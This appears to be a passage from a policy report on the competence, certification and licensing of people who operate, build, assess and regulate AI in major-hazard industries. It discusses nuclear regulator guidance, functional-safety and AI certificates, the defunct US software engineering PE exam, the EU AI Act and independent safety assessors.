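Adelard lists six kinds of knowledge that people who operate AI in nuclear plants need: general digital skills, basic computing, an understanding of AI and data, an awareness of how language can mislead a model, ethical judgement, and knowledge of the nuclear application. It drew the list from existing literature and set no levels or tests. Adelard says that defining the competences, behaviour and mindset operators need still requires research, so the report does not yet give ONR inspectors a standard they can apply to a control room.

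The last item is the most demanding. Adelard says that before operators can take responsibility for an AI system's output, they need to be able, in a sense, to do the task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools. This is a sensible test for a model that summarises plant data or schedules maintenance. It is harder to meet for tasks that neither people nor conventional software can practicably perform, which is where Adelard sees the greatest potential benefits. For example, an operator cannot redo by hand a prediction drawn from millions of sensor readings. She might instead have to show that she can recognise an implausible prediction and knows what to do without it.

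People who supervise a largely autonomous system get little practice in running it, so IET says they need training for abnormal conditions unless the system can reach a safe state by itself. Drills would have to continue as long as the system is in service.

How much a user must understand about the model depends on the job. IET says some users need to know the model's assumptions and the principles of the safety argument, while others need to know only the limits on use, which the supplier can put in a safety manual. The limits are probably enough for a maintenance worker who receives a list of pumps to inspect. A driller who must decide within seconds whether to trust the kick detector comes closer to needing the assumptions and the safety argument as well.

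### Certificates in functional safety and in AI

TÜV Rheinland's *FS Engineer* describes an established certificate for individuals. Candidates normally need an engineering degree and three years' practical experience in functional safety, and they must attend a complete course and pass an exam. Those without that experience can take the exam first and receive the certificate once they have the three years. The training topics include safety instrumented systems, machinery and process hazard assessment, but not AI.

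The certificate lasts five years. For the first renewal, the holder sends a letter from an employer or customer and a list of recent projects, and pays €400. TÜV Rheinland requires another exam only at the second renewal, which then lasts ten years. An engineer who passed in 2016 could therefore have reached 2026 without taking another exam. A ten-year gap may be acceptable for the design of a pressure trip, but it would be long for a syllabus on neural networks.

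Newer certificates combine safety engineering and machine learning. Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, offers an exam for safety engineers, data scientists, managers and staff of testing organisations. The exam, described in *Data Scientist Specialized in Assuring Safety*, covers the basics of both fields, the relevant standards, safety arguments for AI components, and safety measures for specification, design, data, testing and analysis.

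The exam's content is close to what Bergh found missing, but four of the six abilities that Fraunhofer lists are forms of knowledge, such as an overview of safety engineering. The other two, classifying standards and applying safety arguments, are practical skills. Fraunhofer also labels the certificate "non-accredited area", so an accreditation body may not have checked how it runs this exam. The certificate is good evidence that a data scientist can follow a conversation with a safety engineer, but weaker evidence that she could find the hazards in a drilling system.

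*UL Certified Artificial Intelligence Professional*, from the American testing company UL Solutions, describes a foundation course that requires basic programming skills. Candidates must pass its exam before they can take the more advanced certificate in machine learning for the safety of autonomous systems. A separate UL Solutions course, *Become an AI Practitioner*, covers AI for safety-critical systems, including the EU AI Act and standards for road vehicles and autonomous products. These courses suit people who work on driver assistance and self-driving cars better than those who work on chemical plants.

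Other programs teach AI to people who already know about safety. In May 2026, the American Society of Safety Professionals (ASSP, 2026) announced a certificate with the University of Alabama at Birmingham for staff who have to evaluate and govern AI at work. Its students know about workplace hazards, which few data scientists do, but many will have spent their careers preventing injuries rather than major accidents such as explosions.

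HSE says that an employer should not accept any certificate in place of its own assessment. A certificate can save the employer some effort, but the employer should ask whether the exam came straight after the course, when it may have tested short-term memory, and whether it covered real work in a similar industry. Exams for the new AI certificates often will not have covered such work.

### The American licence for software engineers

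American states license professional engineers, and the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) sets the exams. Texas became the first state to license software engineers in 1998, and NCEES introduced a dedicated exam in 2013. In 2018, NCEES decided to end the exam after the April 2019 sitting because few people took it.

The software engineering PE exam attracted 81 candidates in the first five of its seven annual sittings, or about 16 per sitting. For April 2018, NCEES counted 19 registrations, while NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) gives 17 approved candidates, perhaps because the two counted different stages of the application. In April 2017, 15 people took the software exam for the first time, compared with 317 for chemical engineering and 55 for naval architecture and marine engineering. NCEES reviews any exam with fewer than 50 first-time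 candidates in two consecutive sittings.

The low numbers had at least two causes. Candidates first had to pass a general engineering exam, and IEEE-USA, which represents American electrical and computer engineers, says that many competent software engineers lack the background for it. NCEES's director of exam services told the National Society of Professional Engineers that people have little reason to take an exam when state boards do not regulate the profession.

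Few software engineers sat the exam, which suggests that a voluntary licence for machine-learning engineers would attract few candidates unless buyers or the law required it. A general exam on subjects they never studied would put off more. Too few engineers sat the exam to show whether licensed ones write safer software, so the episode is not evidence that licensing is wrong for software or for AI.

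A regulator could require a qualified person to approve the safety argument for an AI system in a hazardous plant. British nuclear site licences already tie competence to the task in this way. This might work better than licensing everyone who trains models, because most of them never work on anything that could cause a major accident, and a licence for all of them would be expensive and hard to define. Frontier models are harder to cover this way because the developer often doesn't know which hazardous uses its customers will find.

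### What standards and the EU AI Act ask for

The IET says the basic competence requirements of IEC 61508 still apply when a safety system contains AI, and that they now include understanding the technology's limitations. The newer AI standards add less on competence than their titles suggest. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, so it imposes no requirements on staff. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles and works alongside the existing car safety standard, ISO 26262, which already requires companies to manage competence.

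The competence clause of ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard for AI, requires an organisation to decide what competence its people need for work that affects its AI, make sure they have it through education, training or experience, and keep evidence. Because the organisation decides what that competence includes, a company that has never heard of barrier independence will not require staff to understand it, and an auditor could still find its training records complete. The standard is therefore most useful to a company that already knows which hazards it has to control.

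The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required providers and deployers of AI to take measures to give their staff a sufficient level of "AI literacy". The level required depended on what staff already knew and where they would use the system. The Act set no exam or syllabus. An hour's online course might have been enough for staff using an AI office assistant, but probably not for those using the kick detector. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed removing this duty and instead requiring governments and the Commission to encourage such training.

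The Act is stricter for high-risk systems, requiring deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority matters as much as competence and training, because a trained operator who isn't allowed to stop the system is a poor safeguard. The duties for high-risk systems will apply from December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as safety components in the supply of gas, water or electricity, and from August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

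### Who is fit to be an auditor

Several older industries use independent safety assessors, who judge whether a system's safety requirements are adequate and whether the system meets them. The ISA Working Group's *Competency Framework for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2013) says these assessors need suitable behaviour, technical skills such as auditing and safety analysis, and knowledge of the field, including the technology, the law and the relevant standards.

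Suitable behaviour for an assessor includes resisting improper influence and recognising when independence is at risk. The ISA Working Group notes that buyers do not usually specify behaviour when they hire an assessor, although the assessor's own employer should. The omission is odd because QinetiQ failed over the Nimrod by approving work it had not properly examined, and more knowledge of aircraft would not obviously have prevented that. A buyer could at least ask when an assessor last refused to approve something, and what happened next.

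The framework describes three levels of competence. A supervised practitioner works under someone more senior, a practitioner works alone, and an expert can handle new situations and knows how systems have failed before. By that description, assessing a frontier model requires an expert, because almost every case is new. Few people could have that depth in all three of machine learning, auditing and a threat such as biological weapons, so it is more realistic for a team to supply the competence together, which the framework allows.

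The working group also expects the buyer to be competent enough to judge the assessor's evidence, or to hire an adviser who is. OpenAI chose its four outside assessors itself. It has the technical knowledge to judge their skill, but it also has an interest in the result. A regulator that approved assessors would remove part of that conflict of interest, if its staff could tell a strong assessor from a weak one.

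Certification companies can also have a conflict of interest when they advise the clients they assess. UL Solutions' *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services*, for example, offers training, advice and assessments of AI products. This can help newcomers learn what an assessor will look for, but an assessor may be reluctant to fault a design that a colleague recommended. Using separate teams for advice and assessment reduces this risk, and buyers can ask whether a firm does so.

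### Learning together with the regulator

A regulatory sandbox is a trial in which companies and a regulator work through a new technology together before anyone has to approve it for real use. In 2023 the ONR and a nuclear industry research body funded one on AI, and Adelard wrote example safety, security and environmental cases for it to find which parts were hard to justify. A sandbox lets companies learn what a regulator will ask before they spend money on a design, and the regulator learns what suppliers can and cannot demonstrate.

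HSE took part in that work along with the Environment Agency, and has set up two sandboxes of its own, both about construction. One looked at what stops building companies from adopting new safety technology, and the other brought regulators, builders and technology developers together to explore digital tools. HSE has also studied AI in process safety with support from the UK's AI Security Institute. The sandboxes reach few companies. Those that volunteer are probably more willing than most to talk to a regulator, and a supplier that doesn't know the rules exist is unlikely to apply.

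Regulators also have gaps in their knowledge of AI. HSE says that it is still building its capability and experience in AI, and that benchmarks for using AI safely have yet to be developed. For 2026/27 it plans new guidance on how health and safety law applies to AI, and research into how relying on AI affects people's own performance in major-hazard industries. The ONR hired the consultancy Adelard to review AI in 2020 and again for the 2026 report. Hiring consultants is a reasonable start, but an inspector in a control room needs to know enough about AI to judge which of the operator's answers to doubt.

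Mixed teams can spread knowledge more widely than sandboxes do. IET observes that safety engineers and AI specialists have rarely experienced each other's field, and that much of what older professions learned from accidents is so embedded in their working practices that people no longer notice it. For example, a process engineer may insist on a separate sensor for a shutdown valve without being able to name the accident that led to the rule. A data scientist who reads only the written standard could miss the reason and remove the sensor to save money. If they work on the same design, the data scientist can ask the engineer why the sensor is there.

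A company can bring in such habits directly by recruiting from hazardous industries, as Uber did after the Tempe crash. But HSE warns that recruits with the right skills may not know the culture they will work in. A nuclear engineer at an AI company would need to learn how training changes a model and why an old test result may no longer hold. The company would also have to give her a say before the design is fixed, since Boeing had many experienced engineers whose doubts had no effect.

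### Whether training prevents accidents

Much of the evidence comes from accidents. HSE's *Why is competence important?* says that poor management of competence contributed to the disasters at Texas City and at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia. This is good evidence that a lack of competence can help cause an accident, but weaker evidence that a course would have prevented one, because those plants had other serious faults. The same page says that training is important but not enough on its own, since people also need practice to consolidate what they learn.

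Cockton and colleagues report that HSE's 2021 inspections of chemical sites linked poor performance to leaders' lack of competence in major hazards. They recommend a course in process safety leadership as an effective remedy. But the inspections didn't compare these leaders with those at well-run sites, who might have had just as little formal training. Cockton also sits on the board of a process safety competence programme, so she isn't a neutral judge of such courses, although she is well placed to know what leaders lack.

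Researchers could test a course fairly without waiting for explosions by offering it to a randomly chosen half of a group of plants, and to the rest a year later. Before the second half took the course, they could compare the share of safety equipment checks that were overdue in each half. If that share had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across sites, about 63 sites in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall of five points. For AI suppliers, the researchers could count how many planted design faults each team found.

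Better accident records would also help. HSE plans to consult on changes to the rules for reporting workplace accidents, and could ask companies to record whether AI contributed and who built and approved the system.

### Box-ticking, scarce assessors and old syllabuses

Competence schemes can become paperwork exercises, as their critics say. HSE's *Core topic 1*, its guidance for major-hazard sites, warns against schemes that deal only with personal safety or consist of one-off training on the COMAH rules. A company can avoid much of this risk by assessing people on real work, because it is hard to fake an answer when an assessor points to a sensor on a drawing and asks what would happen if it failed.

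In *Competence Criteria for Safety Practitioners*, a message to a system safety mailing list, a practitioner makes the more precise complaint that the scale from supervised practitioner to expert is unworkable because it mixes different abilities. The writer uses an invented technique, "flobbing", to distinguish doing it, teaching it, reviewing it and being an informed customer for it. This distinction is useful for AI projects. A data scientist on the kick detector does not need to lead a HAZOP, but she must be able to contribute to one and understand its results. The rig owner needs to know enough to reject a bad one. The IET's *Code of Practice* on competence does ask for evidence about specific tasks, so a company can use it without relying on the general level.

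Few assessors understand both AI and major hazards, though the work need not take much of their time. Assessing 40 engineers every three years, with a full day for each, would take about 13 days a year. Two assessors, one from each field, could also examine a candidate together. HSE accepts less rigorous assessment where the risk is lower, so companies could reserve the few specialists for systems that control something dangerous. If a regulator required everyone to be certified at once, many assessments would probably be rushed and done by people who know only one of the two fields.

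Syllabuses also date quickly, but some parts last much longer than others. A 2021 course on language models would be of little use today, while a 1990 lesson on why two barriers should not share a power supply is still correct. Certifiers could make certification in safety principles valid for a long time and require a short update on AI every year. HSE's guidance already tells companies to review their criteria when tools or standards change or new incidents are published. An employer that did this after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would have added a question about what an isolated test environment can still reach.
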